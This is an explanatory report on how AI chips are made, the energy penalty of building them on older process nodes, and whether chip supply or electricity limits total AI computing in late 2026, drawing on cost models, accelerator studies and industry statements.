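# Simpler ways to make chips, and whether less efficient chips would make electricity the limit on computing

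## How chips are made, and what limits total computing

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon that carries billions of transistors, electrical switches that together store data and do arithmetic. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds. Neither company can expand quickly, so people are interested in easier ways to produce large amounts of computing. Manufacturers could run factories on older processes, assemble large chips from small pieces, stamp patterns onto the silicon, or write the patterns directly with a beam of electrons. Some of these methods produce chips that need more electricity for the same work. If manufacturers built enough of those chips,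 a shortage of electricity might replace the shortage of chips.

How likely that is depends mostly on how much extra energy a simpler chip uses and how much electricity is left after powering the existing chips.

### From wafer to working chip

The first step in making a chip is designing it, which takes a year or longer for a cutting-edge AI chip, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Designers lay out the circuit for one process node, or generation of manufacturing. Nodes have names such as 7 nm and 3 nm (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), but these no longer match the size of any feature on the chip. Specialists then turn the layout into a set of photomasks, plates that each hold the pattern for one layer, like a stencil.

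The factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure, smooth silicon, usually 300 mm across. It deposits a thin film on the wafer and covers the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. In lithography, ultraviolet light transfers the mask's pattern to the resist, and a developer then opens gaps in the resist according to that pattern. Etching removes the film under the gaps, and the fab washes away the remaining resist, leaving the patterned film. At certain points, an implanter shoots atoms of other elements into the silicon so that different parts of a transistor conduct differently. The fab also polishes and cleans the wafer between steps.

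The fab repeats this cycle until the transistors are complete. The whole wafer goes through each step, so the fab makes trillions of transistors together. The fab then adds the wiring in many layers of metal and insulator, using much the same cycle of deposition, lithography, etching and polishing.

A second facility usually cuts the wafer into rectangular dies, tests them and packages the good ones. For most chips, the package mainly provides protection and connectors. An AI chip's package also connects the logic die, which does the arithmetic, to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, often through another piece of silicon underneath. TSMC calls its version CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. An AI chip therefore depends on three supplies that can run short separately: logic dies, HBM and advanced packaging.

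### Why a leading-edge factory is hard to copy

The lithography machine sets how fine a pattern the fab can print. The relevant measure is the half-pitch, half the distance from one line to the next, and its smallest value is roughly

half-pitch = k₁ · λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k₁ is a factor that cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nm and an NA of 1.35, which puts the floor at about 36 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light. At an NA of 0.33 their floor is about 10 nm, though fabs in practice stay a little above it. A fab without EUV can still make finer patterns than 36 nm by exposing or processing one layer several times, a method called DUV multi-patterning, but each repetition adds steps and chances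 for error.

EUV light is hard to produce and handle. A laser hits droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, turning them into plasma that emits the light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum, and the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. One EUV machine at an Intel plant weighs 165 tons.

A company that acquired the machines would still be far from having a working fab. Fabrication takes hundreds of steps in sequence, and a fault at any of them can ruin a die. If a process has 500 steps and each leaves 99.9% of the dies unharmed, then 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, of the dies survive. At 99.99% per step, about 95% survive. The share of dies that work is called the yield, and much of a fab's know-how is in raising it by finding and fixing small faults. Each layer must also line up with the one below it. Engineers call the accuracy of this alignment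 overlay, and at the leading edge the tolerance is a few nanometres across a wafer 300 mm wide, or around one part in a hundred million.

TSMC now needs five to seven years to develop a new process such as its coming A14, build the capacity and bring it to high volume, its chairman, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Adding a fab for an existing process takes two to four years, and sometimes longer, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. TSMC raised its capital budget for 2026 to between $60 billion and $64 billion, but most of what it buys this year won't produce wafers until later years.

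### Larger transistors and simpler pattern tools

People who propose "simpler chips" can mean two quite different things, and the difference matters a great deal for electricity.

One proposal is to go back to a mature node, an older process with larger transistors and well-understood tools and methods. A fab for a mature node can do without EUV and has looser tolerances, and many more engineers know how to run it. But a larger transistor takes more energy each time it switches, so the chip uses more energy on every operation.

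The other proposal keeps the small transistors and changes only the tool that draws them. A stamp or an electron beam might replace the EUV machine. A finished transistor's energy use depends on its dimensions, materials and voltage, whichever tool drew the pattern. If a stamping machine could produce exactly the transistors of a 3 nm process, its chips would use as much electricity as TSMC's. The difficulties would be throughput (how many wafers the tool processes per hour), defects and overlay. The tool would also replace only the lithography step, so the fab would still have to deposit, etch, implant, wire and polish to leading-edge standards.

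Simplifying how chips are made can also make them use more energy. A tool that aligns layers poorly, for example, has this effect because designers have to leave wider margins and draw larger features. DUV multi-patterning, by contrast, makes smaller transistors with older machines but lengthens the process. Assembling a large chip from small dies, or chiplets, need not change the transistors, but sending data between dies takes extra energy.

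Whether electricity limits computing depends mostly on the energy chips use while running, not the energy used to make them. As a rough calculation, an AI chip that draws 1,000 watts for five years uses about 44,000 kilowatt-hours. If making a wafer took 5,000 kilowatt-hours and the wafer gave 50 good dies, each logic die would take 100 kilowatt-hours to make. The chip would use more than 400 times that much while running, and memory and packaging would hardly add enough manufacturing energy to close the gap.

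### Why smaller transistors use less energy

When a transistor switches, it charges or discharges a tiny capacitor, formed by the wire it drives and the inputs of the transistors at the other end. Charging a capacitance to a voltage V draws energy from the supply equal to

switching energy ≈ capacitance × V²

Half of this energy turns to heat while the capacitor charges, and the other half when it discharges. A single multiplication involves a great many of these charges and discharges, which together account for a large part of the energy per operation.

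Shrinking a transistor lowers its capacitance roughly in proportion to its length. For decades engineers also lowered the voltage as transistors shrank. If every dimension and the voltage both fall to 0.7 of their former values, switching energy falls to 0.7 × 0.7², or about a third. Voltage stopped falling at this rate in the mid-2000s, after dropping from 5 volts in the 1980s to a little over 1 volt. Since then it has fallen only to around 0.7 or 0.8 volts. With the voltage fixed, the same shrink saves 30% of the switching energy instead of about two-thirds.

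Leakage stopped the supply voltage from falling. A transistor that is switched off still lets a little current through. To keep a chip fast at a lower supply voltage, designers have to lower the threshold voltage at which its transistors turn on, and each reduction of 60 to 100 millivolts multiplies the leakage by about ten. A chip leaks whether or not it is computing, so a slow chip loses more energy to leakage per operation.

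Recent process generations fit this picture. TSMC expects A14 to use 25 to 30% less power than its predecessor, N2, at the same speed. The density gain is modest, close to 20%, so a fair part of the saving presumably comes from better transistor design. A chip one generation behind would use about 1.3 to 1.4 times as much energy for the same work, at least in its logic.

The qualification about logic matters because a chip also uses energy to move data. A millimetre of wire has about the same capacitance on an old chip as on a new one, and a read from HBM takes the same energy whichever logic die it serves. An older process therefore directly increases only part of the energy use. However, larger transistors spread a circuit over more silicon, which lengthens the wires. The energy penalty for a whole system can thus differ a good deal from the penalty for its transistors, so it must be clear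 which one a comparison covers.

Still more factors affect comparisons between actual products. According to Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, from 2020, but the newer process accounts for only part of the gain. The rest comes from design and, in many comparisons, from shorter number formats, since halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's throughput. Measuring the efficiency penalty fairly requires comparing the energy two chips use per operation in the same format.

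### Chips, power and total computing

A short formula connects energy per operation to the total amount of computing. The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Let N be the number of chips, r the speed of each in FLOP per second, P the power available in watts and e the energy per FLOP in joules. The chips can do at most N·r operations per second. The electricity can support at most P/e, since a watt is a joule per second. Total computing C is the smaller of the two:

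C = min(N·r, P/e)

The smaller term sets the limit, and raising the other has no effect. Here e has to include all the electricity the data centre uses to run a chip, including memory, networking and cooling. Then r·e is the power per chip in watts, and chips are the scarce input as long as N·r·e is less than P. For a rough sense of scale, Epoch AI counts about 20 million AI chips shipped by the end of 2025 and gives around 1,000 watts for a single chip at full load. Multiplying these gives 20 gigawatts, which is probably somewhat high for the chips alone because older models draw less power, but is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that AI data centres had a capacity of tens of gigawatts.

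Suppose the world switches to a simpler kind of chip, which multiplies the number of chips by a, the speed of each chip by b, and the energy per operation by k, the efficiency penalty. The limit that chip supply sets on total computing is then multiplied by a·b, and the limit set by electricity is divided by k. For example, if there are ten times as many chips, and each is a quarter as fast and uses four times as much energy per operation, the chip limit rises to 2.5 times its previous level and the electricity limit falls to a quarter of its previous level.

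In a hypothetical example, an operator has 1 gigawatt of power and 800,000 leading-edge chips. Each chip performs 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 0.5 picojoules per FLOP (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule), so it draws 1 kilowatt. The chips can deliver 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP per second and the power could support 2 × 10²¹, so chips are the limit and 200 megawatts go unused. Replacing the whole fleet with the simpler chips just described would reduce the computing that the power could support to 0.5 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. The operator would lose more than two-thirds of its computing, even with ten times as many chips available.

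A sensible operator would instead keep the good chips and run simpler ones on the idle 200 megawatts. That adds 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 6%. With 5 gigawatts available instead of 1, the same policy could add 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP per second and more than double the total. In general, if s is the available power divided by the power the present chips use, adding simpler chips alongside them can raise total computing by at most a fraction (s − 1)/k. Replacing the present chips with simpler ones can raise it only if s is greater than k.

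When s = 1, all the power is already in use, so simpler chips add no computing. They reduce total computing if they take power from better chips, because each watt moved to them does only 1/k as much work. This is true even if the simpler chips are free. They can also displace better chips indirectly, by using HBM or packaging that could have gone to leading-edge chips.

The formula is a simplification. Utilities can raise P by building more generation, and operators can lower e by running chips slowly at reduced voltage. A single world total also doesn't show local shortages, which arise because power is harder to move than chips. One company may have an electrified building with no chips while another has processors but no grid connection. China has limited access to advanced chips but a large power supply, so its position differs from that of the United States.

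### Which input is scarce in late 2026

The main limit on total computing has changed at least once in two years. CNAS describes power for data centres as the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, and chip production as the tightest one in 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in February 2026 that the bottleneck "goes back and forth" and was chips again. Chips are scarce partly because chipmakers invested too little early in the boom. TSMC and the large memory companies spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, so they now lack fabs they could have started in those years.

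Logic capacity is tightest at the 3 nm node, which is used to make the newest AI chips. TSMC's 3 nm lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and have run near or above 100% since late that year, partly because the company put off maintenance. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, while TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year. Better chips account for some of the difference, and the rest comes from AI companies outbidding smartphone makers for existing capacity. At 3 nm, little capacity is left for AI companies to take from other buyers.

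Memory is also in short supply. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM but only about 12% of its advanced logic, so a new source of logic dies would have done little to relieve the shortage that year. Packaging has since become easier to get, but HBM is still scarce. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, and the head of SK Hynix, one of the three main producers, has said the shortage could last until 2030. N in the formula counts complete chips, so a simpler way to make logic raises N only as far as the supply of memory and packaging allows, unless the design doesn't need HBM.

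Other observers consider power the main limit. Yu (2026) took this view in June in *Power, not chips, is now the binding constraint for AI data centers*, emphasizing whether electricity could arrive on time. In September, the market research firm TrendForce saw the next bottleneck moving from chips to power and the grid, as IT之家's *集邦咨询：AI基建瓶颈正从“缺芯”转向“缺电”* (2026) reported. Construction is also a problem, since by June builders had started only half of the American data centres due to open in 2026, according to ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026).

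TSMC has an obvious reason to check whether its customers can power the chips they order, since its fabs would be left empty if they could not. The company said on 15 October that it had considered data-centre construction, electricity supply and its customers' finances, and that demand still exceeded what it could make. It expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, and it had sent a team to the United States to check on power and building progress, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. This statement is better evidence than a supplier's optimism usually is because TSMC would bear much of the loss from overbuilding, although it also sells the product it describes as scarce and its share price could benefit from the message.

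The November reports have not changed this much. Chen (2026), in *AI investment doubts rise, but chip demand keeps surging*, described delays caused by power and permits while chip demand kept rising, and on 23 November DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026) again reported advanced capacity in short supply. On balance, chips, including memory, look slightly scarcer than power for most buyers at the end of 2026, but power is already the limit at some sites. In the formula, s is probably above 1 for the industry as a whole, but perhaps not by much, which would leave little room for chips with a large energy penalty.

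If a new fab takes the usual two to four years, one ordered today would start production in 2028 at the earliest. Its chips would depend on the power available from then on, and by that time the balance between chip supply and electricity supply may well have shifted again.

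## How large is the energy penalty of an older process? Cost models and a 12 nm accelerator study

Published estimates of older chips' disadvantage range from a factor of 33 to none. Much of the spread arises because some researchers compared costs and others compared speed, they started from different nodes, and one group redesigned the older chip before comparing it. The efficiency penalty k covers only the energy that the older process itself adds to each operation, so most of the published results need some conversion to give a value for k.

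### The 33-fold figure

In 2020, as the American government considered how to control access to AI technology, Saif Khan and Alexander Mann published *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They examined the cost of doing without the newest chips and concluded that using older AI chips would make costs and delays at least ten times greater.

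Khan and Mann's cost model estimates costs for a company that designs a chip and pays TSMC to make it. It starts with Nvidia's P100, a graphics processor (GPU) with 15.3 billion transistors on a 610 mm² die, which TSMC made at 16 nm. Leiphone's *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan?* (2020) describes how they imagined a 5 nm chip of the same area, which would hold 90.7 billion transistors. They kept that transistor count for each older node, back to 90 nm, so the older versions need far more silicon. At 16 nm, the chip would cover about 3,600 mm², more than four times the largest die that a lithography machine can expose at once, so the model's "chip" at that node is really several chips.

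CSET's estimated price for a finished wafer rises from $3,984 at 16/12 nm to $9,346 at 7 nm and $16,988 at 5 nm. But a 5 nm wafer holds about 71 of these chips, while a 16 nm wafer holds only 12. The silicon for one chip therefore costs $331 at 16/12 nm, $233 at 7 nm and $238 at 5 nm. Design adds $108 to the 5 nm chip, and packaging and testing add $80, for a production cost of $426.

Khan and Mann then added the cost of the electricity the chip would use. The table shows their figures for four nodes, rounded to the nearest $10, along with the production cost plus three years of electricity.

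| Node | Production cost | Electricity per year | Three-year total | Total relative to 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | $3,880 | $9,670 | $32,900 | 33 |
| 16/12 nm | $580 | $620 | $2,440 | 2.4 |
| 7 nm | $420 | $240 | $1,150 | 1.1 |
| 5 nm | $430 | $190 | $1,010 | 1 |

The factor of 33 is between 5 nm and 90 nm, a process from the mid-2000s, but people still repeat it without naming the nodes. Buteau's *compute is not a commodity* summarizes a 2026 paper by Wenqiang Lu that cites it as the advantage of "leading-node" over "trailing-node" chips. Buteau sensibly warns against treating it as a constant. A reader in 2026 could easily take "trailing-node" to mean 7 nm or 12 nm, for which the same model gives factors of 1.1 and 2.4.

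The tenfold figure has a similar problem. In *Why AI Chips Matter*, Khan (2020) wrote that chips made with state-of-the-art processes were at least ten times as cost-effective over a three-year life as similar chips made with old ones. An endnote defines "state-of-the-art" as 16 nm or below, which includes 12 nm, so the claim isn't evidence against a 12 nm chip.

In the model, the electricity to run a chip overtakes its production cost after about five months at 90 nm, eleven months at 16/12 nm and a little over two years at 5 nm. Halving the electricity price would delay this, but would reduce the cost advantage of 5 nm only modestly. The three-year total would fall to about $18,400 for the 90 nm chip and about $720 for the 5 nm chip, a ratio of 26 instead of 33. For the 16/12 nm chip, the ratio to 5 nm would fall from 2.4 to 2.1. Even with free electricity, the 90 nm chip would cost 9 times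 as much as the 5 nm chip, because the old process needs much more silicon.

The amount of electricity each chip uses doesn't depend on its price, and this is the part of the model that bears on k. The electricity column implies that a 16/12 nm chip uses about 3.2 times as much energy as a 5 nm chip for the same work, and a 7 nm chip about 1.25 times as much. The 7 nm figure may be too low, because the accompanying text on CSET's site says 5 nm chips use 30% less power than 7 nm chips at equal performance, which would make the penalty 1.4.

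Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, criticized Khan and Mann's production cost estimates. Khan and Mann wrote off about 25% of a fab's remaining value each year, whereas TSMC writes off equipment in equal parts over five years and buildings over ten, so its 90 nm equipment had long been fully written off. They also applied the same ratio of profit to cost at every node, although TSMC earns higher margins on old processes than on new ones. Jones found their wafer prices too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm, by less than a factor of ten. He sells competing cost models, so he had a commercial reason to criticize this one, but his explanation of TSMC's accounting is specific. Correcting the errors he describes would make leading-edge chips look less expensive relative to older ones, but it would not change the energy figures.

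A larger omission is the gap between what a chip costs to make and what buyers pay for it. In the CSET model, electricity makes up over 60% of the three-year cost of a 7 nm chip. By contrast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) puts lifetime electricity at roughly 10% of the total cost of Nvidia's A100, which is also a 7 nm chip. Buyers paid upwards of $10,000 for an A100, including memory and Nvidia's profit, compared with the model's $420. At such prices, the electricity bill alone would deter few buyers from using a somewhat less efficient chip. If manufacturers cut the price of the hardware a hundredfold, however, the same electricity would be over 90% of the total, making energy the main expense even where power was plentiful.

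### Design costs and the size of the workload

Designing a chip for an old node is also cheaper. In *Moonwalk*, Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues (2017) studied data centres filled with custom chips for one of four tasks: mining Bitcoin, mining Litecoin, converting video and running neural networks. For nodes from 250 nm to 16 nm, they searched through die sizes, voltages and cooling arrangements for the server with the lowest total cost of ownership (buying and running the equipment) per unit of speed. They then added one-off costs, such as engineers' time, licences for ready-made circuit blocks, and photomasks. A set of masks cost about $65,000 at 250 nm, $1.25 million at 40 nm and $5.7 million at 16 nm.

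Their neural-network case shows how the cheapest node depends on the size of the workload. Let W be what the whole workload would cost on ordinary GPUs. With custom chips it costs

total cost = design cost + W · (c / c_GPU)

where c is the cost of ownership per unit of speed with the custom chip and c_GPU is the same for the GPU. Khazraee and colleagues estimated the design cost at $3.3 million for 40 nm, $4.3 million for 28 nm and $8.6 million for 16 nm. The ratio c / c_GPU is 0.57% at 40 nm, 0.25% at 28 nm and 0.10% at 16 nm. Moving from 40 nm to 28 nm therefore adds about $1 million in design costs and saves 0.32% of W, which pays off once W exceeds $326 million. By the same arithmetic, 16 nm becomes cheapest at about $2.9 billion. Averaged over the four tasks (as a geometric mean), the threshold for 16 nm was $6.36 billion.

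Those thresholds sound high because they refer to spending on a very inefficient alternative, the Nvidia K20X of 2012. A workload that would cost $2.9 billion on K20X servers costs only about $7 million on the 28 nm custom chips, plus the cost of designing them. A company that expects to spend more than about $7 million on owning and running 28 nm chips should therefore prefer 16 nm. Design costs have risen steeply since 2017. Leiphone cites estimates from the consultancy International Business Strategies of $63 million for a 28 nm chip and $476 million for a 5 nm one. But a company with $10 billion to spend on chips would recover the difference by saving about 4%. The argument for old nodes in *Moonwalk* holds for small, specialized services, but large AI developers spend far too much for it to apply to them.

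The study's neural-network servers draw 19.6 watts per trillion operations per second at 40 nm, 7.4 watts at 28 nm and 2.7 watts at 16 nm. The 40 nm version thus uses 7.2 times as much energy per operation as the 16 nm version, which seems far more than the change in transistor size would explain. Most of the gap arises because Khazraee and colleagues assumed that users needed quick answers and so ran every version at about 607 MHz. The 40 nm chip needs 1.285 volts to reach that speed, compared with 0.615 volts for the 16 nm chip. Switching energy rises with the square of the voltage, so voltage alone accounts for a factor of 4.4, and everything else accounts for the remaining factor of 1.7.

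Bitcoin mining has no such deadline. The cheapest mining servers run at 0.42 to 0.46 volts on all three nodes, with the older chips at lower clock speeds, and the penalty of 40 nm relative to 16 nm is only 2.7. An operator with plenty of old chips can therefore reduce k by running them slowly, but needs more of them for the same output.

In *Moonwalk*, Khazraee and colleagues also make a general estimate of energy per operation from feature width and voltage. It falls by a factor of 8.8 from 90 nm to 16 nm, whereas Khan and Mann's electricity figures imply a factor of about 16. Neither group measured the same circuit on both processes. The *Moonwalk* estimate takes the feature width from the name of the node, which is a weak guide at 16 nm, while Khan and Mann's figures fall about as fast as TSMC's advertised power savings would imply. The two results differ by about a factor of two, which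 is a fair indication of how uncertain such estimates are.

### From 12 nm to 3 nm with the same design

*Moonwalk* stops at 16 nm, where the interesting range for AI chips begins. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, covers the newer nodes. It examines how much faster an AI chip becomes when a manufacturer moves the same design from 12 nm to 3 nm and keeps the die at about 800 mm². The researchers chose 12 nm partly because American export restrictions on China begin below it.

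Their estimates of how transistors change from node to node, with 12 nm set to 1, are as follows.

| | 16 nm | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Power | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Delay | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Wafer price | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Cost per transistor | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

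Area per transistor keeps shrinking down to 3 nm, but power and cost per transistor have nearly stopped improving by 5 nm. A 3 nm chip therefore has many more transistors than a 5 nm chip of the same size, and each uses about as much power as a 5 nm transistor.

More transistors help with only some of the work. The researchers sorted the operations in a neural network into three classes by what limits them. Multiplying large matrices is usually compute-limited, since the arithmetic units are busy most of the time. Adding two long lists of numbers is bandwidth-limited, because the chip does little arithmetic on each number and spends most of its time fetching data from memory. Small or irregular operations, such as looking up scattered entries in a table, can be latency-limited. They keep neither the arithmetic units nor the memory connection busy, because each step has to wait for the previous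 one to finish.

If r is the share of running time that each class takes on the old chip, and s is how much faster the new chip performs it, then

speedup = 1 / (r_bw/s_bw + r_c/s_c + r_l/s_l)

where bw stands for bandwidth, c for compute and l for latency. This is a form of Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that doesn't get faster limits the gain for the whole.

For language models the researchers used 64% compute-limited work and up to 10% latency-limited work, which leaves 26% for bandwidth. They assumed that both chips have the same memory, so s_bw is 1. Arithmetic gets 14.5 times faster, because the 3 nm die has room for 6.7 times as many units and each runs 2.165 times as fast. For latency-limited work they considered several rules, one of which takes the square root of the increase in area, or 2.6. The speedup is then

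1 / (0.26/1 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6) = 1 / 0.343 ≈ 2.9

The memory-limited quarter of the work now takes three-quarters of the time, so even infinitely fast arithmetic would raise the overall speedup only to about 3.3. The same calculation gives a speedup over 12 nm of 2.0 at 7 nm and 2.9 at 3 nm, so going from 7 nm to 3 nm gives a speedup of 1.45. For an even split between compute and other work, which the researchers consider typical of many other neural networks, moving to 3 nm gives a speedup of at most 2.1 from 12 nm and 1.3 from 7 nm. Under a traditional reading of Moore's law, with density doubling in each of three generations, the expected speedup would have been 8.

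The researchers tested the formula on two real chips, Nvidia's 12 nm V100 and its 7 nm A100. For BERT, an early language model from Google, it predicted that the A100 would be 2.3 times as fast, and they measured 2.1. It was less accurate for a recommendation model, where it predicted 1.8 and they measured 1.2. But this test used the A100's actual memory, which made bandwidth-limited operations about 1.7 times as fast. Keeping s_bw at 1 is reasonable for isolating the effect of the transistors, since designers can attach fast memory to a 12 nm chip too. It is less realistic for comparing products, because new processors usually come with new memory. If bandwidth doubled between the 12 nm and 3 nm chips, the speedup in the worked case would be 4.7.

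The 64% is also questionable. The formula requires shares of running time on the older chip, but the researchers derived the 64% from a hypothetical 3 nm successor to Nvidia's H100. On the V100, they measured BERT's work as 72% compute-limited, 25% bandwidth-limited and 3% latency-limited. With those shares, the formula gives 3.2, so "at most 2.9" is a little too low even on the article's own assumptions.

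The more serious difficulty for estimating electricity use is that the 2.9-fold gain is in speed, and the two chips may draw very different amounts of power. In the table, a 3 nm transistor uses 0.43 times as much power as a 12 nm one. If that means power at the same clock speed, as the researchers' stated method suggests, 14.5 times as much arithmetic would draw about six times as much power. No data centre could cool that chip in the space and with the equipment meant for the old one. If power were held constant, arithmetic could speed up only 2.3 times (1/0.43), and the whole job about 1.7 times.

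The power row is a more direct guide to k. Counting only the logic, it implies that a 12 nm chip uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation as a 3 nm chip of the same design, and a 7 nm chip 1.4 times as much. The 1.4 rests on the assumption that power doesn't fall at all from 5 nm to 3 nm. TSMC advertised a reduction of 25 to 30% for that step, which would raise the 7 nm penalty to about 2. Foundries choose favourable conditions for such claims, and TechInsights' *It's Getting Hot In Here* points out that the claims leave out the rising resistance of thinner wires. The real penalty at 7 nm is probably between 1.4 and 2.

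### A better design on the old process

The other half of *Defying Moore* is about how much a good design can make up for old transistors. The researchers designed a 12 nm accelerator called Galileo and simulated it on MLPerf, a standard set of neural-network tasks.

A GPU uses a good deal of area and energy to be flexible. It has large banks of registers (small, fast stores next to the arithmetic units), circuits for managing thousands of parallel threads, and circuits for 64-bit arithmetic that neural networks don't need. It also relies on large batches of inputs to keep its units busy, which increases memory traffic. Galileo consists of many identical tiles, each with a simple processor core, a unit that performs the same operation on many numbers at once, and a share of the on-chip memory. A small programmable core in each tile sends data to the tiles that will need it, so they don't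 have to request it. One message can go to several tiles, and a special circuit rearranges matrices on the way to the arithmetic units. The pattern of data movement in a neural network is known in advance, so a compiler can plan these transfers before the program runs.

The researchers simulated two versions. G7 roughly matches the arithmetic speed of the 7 nm A100, and G5 comes as close to the 5 nm H100 as a single 12 nm die allows.

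| | G7 | A100 | G5 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node | 12 nm | 7 nm | 12 nm | 5 nm |
| Die area (mm²) | 498 | 840 | 830 | 840 |
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
| Rated power (W) | 200 | 250 | 350 | 350 |
| HBM (GB) | 16 | 40 | 32 | 80 |
| Average energy per operation (pJ) | 0.38 | 2.8 | 0.53 | 1.9 |

In simulation, G7 was 2.5 times as fast as the A100 at inference (running a trained model), with seven times the power efficiency, and 2.2 times as fast at training, with six times the efficiency. G5 was 1.4 times as fast as the H100 at inference, with 3.8 times the efficiency, and 1.1 times as fast at training, with 3.0 times the efficiency. The researchers suggest that specialized 12 nm chips could also lower the total cost of ownership, but they don't estimate it for Galileo.

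If these results held for real chips, k would be below 1. However, most of the advantage disappears when the chips are compared at their peak ratings. Dividing rated power by peak 16-bit speed gives 0.62 picojoules per operation for G7 and 0.80 for the A100. It gives 0.59 for G5 and 0.46 for the H100, so the 12 nm design uses about 1.3 times as much energy per operation as the H100 when both run at full speed. Galileo's large lead in average energy depends on keeping its arithmetic units much busier than Nvidia's chips do. The A100's average of 2.8 picojoules is 3.5 times its peak figure, so on these tasks it spends much of its energy on something other than useful arithmetic.

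That is a weakness of GPUs on many of the MLPerf tasks, several of which involve small models for images or speech. It is probably less of a weakness on today's large language models, whose big matrix multiplications keep a GPU busier. The H100 trained BERT, the MLPerf task most like those models, faster than G5 did. The researchers attribute this to the H100's ability to switch automatically to 8-bit numbers, and point out that a 12 nm chip could do the same.

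The study also covers only a single machine. Its researchers treat connecting many chips as a separate problem, although they cite work in which perfect communication would speed up training by 10 to 40%. Galileo's small memory would make communication between chips a bigger problem. A language model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB in 16-bit numbers, which fits on two H100s but needs five G5s, and passing data between five chips uses energy that the simulation leaves out. Software may also run less well on an actual chip than in simulation, and the researchers describe software development as a significant hurdle for new designs.

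Even if Galileo succeeded completely, k for the process would not change. A company with this design could also have it made at 3 nm, where each operation's logic would use 0.43 times as much energy, according to the researchers' table. The result is more relevant to a buyer who can't obtain leading-edge chips at all. A new design on the old process can recover part of the lost efficiency and may even match a GPU from a newer node, so this buyer needn't accept the inefficiency of a 2017 GPU. But competitors also improve their designs over time, and both the A100 and the H100 are several years old.

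### How much of Nvidia's progress came from transistors

Nvidia's own history supports the view that design matters more than the process. Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist, gave a breakdown in a talk at the Hot Chips conference in 2023. From the K20X of 2012, the GPU that served as the baseline in *Moonwalk*, to the H100 of 2022, the inference speed of a single Nvidia chip rose about 1,000-fold. Dally attributed the gain to four factors:

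16 (number formats) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 2 (sparsity) × 2.5 (process) = 1,000

The number format went from 32 bits to 8. The size and energy use of a multiplier grow roughly with the square of the number of bits, so this change allows about 16 times as many multiplications. Complex instructions make the chip multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which spreads the energy of fetching and decoding one instruction over hundreds of operations. Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. The move from 28 nm to 5 nm contributed a factor of 2.5 and took the industry most of a decade and a great deal of money.

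Some of these speed gains came with higher power use. Khazraee and colleagues list the K20X at 225 watts, and TechInsights lists the H100 at 700 watts, so the 1,000-fold gain in speed is about 300-fold per watt.

The process also contributed more than the factor of 2.5 attributed to it. The H100 has about 80 billion transistors and the K20X about 7 billion, and Nvidia needed many of the extra transistors for the units that handle short formats and complex instructions. For energy alone, multiplying the *Moonwalk* estimate of 2.2 from 28 nm to 16 nm by the *Defying Moore* figure of 3.0 from 16 nm to 5 nm gives a factor of 6.6. Still, most of the improvement came from choices that a designer could also make on an older process. Short formats also work on a 12 nm chip, though they free less die area for memory and other circuits than a full shrink would.

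Dally's breakdown explains much of the disagreement between the other studies. Khan and Mann kept the design and number format fixed and went back to 90 nm, so their ratio reflects only the change in transistors, over many generations. *Defying Moore* also kept the design fixed for its 2.9 figure, but covered a much narrower range of nodes. Its Galileo comparison used a different design and set it against GPUs with a lot of overhead, which produced a gain large enough to hide the penalty of the older process. Comparing an old chip's 16-bit arithmetic with a new chip's 4-bit arithmetic would instead exaggerate that penalty.

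### The likely penalty for 7 nm and for 12–14 nm

For chips with the same design and number format, the evidence puts the logic's energy penalty relative to 3 nm at 1.4 to about 2 for 7 nm and 2.3 to about 5 for 12 nm. The lower figures come from the power row in *Defying Moore*, and the upper ones from foundries' claims. A 30% saving at each of the two steps from 7 nm to 3 nm makes the penalty at 7 nm about 2. Khan and Mann's figures add a further factor of 2.6 between 16/12 nm and 7 nm, which brings the penalty at 16/12 nm to about 5. A 14 nm chip should usually do slightly worse than a 12 nm one, because 12 nm processes are mostly refinements of 14 and 16 nm ones. The scaling table puts 16 nm at 3.0.

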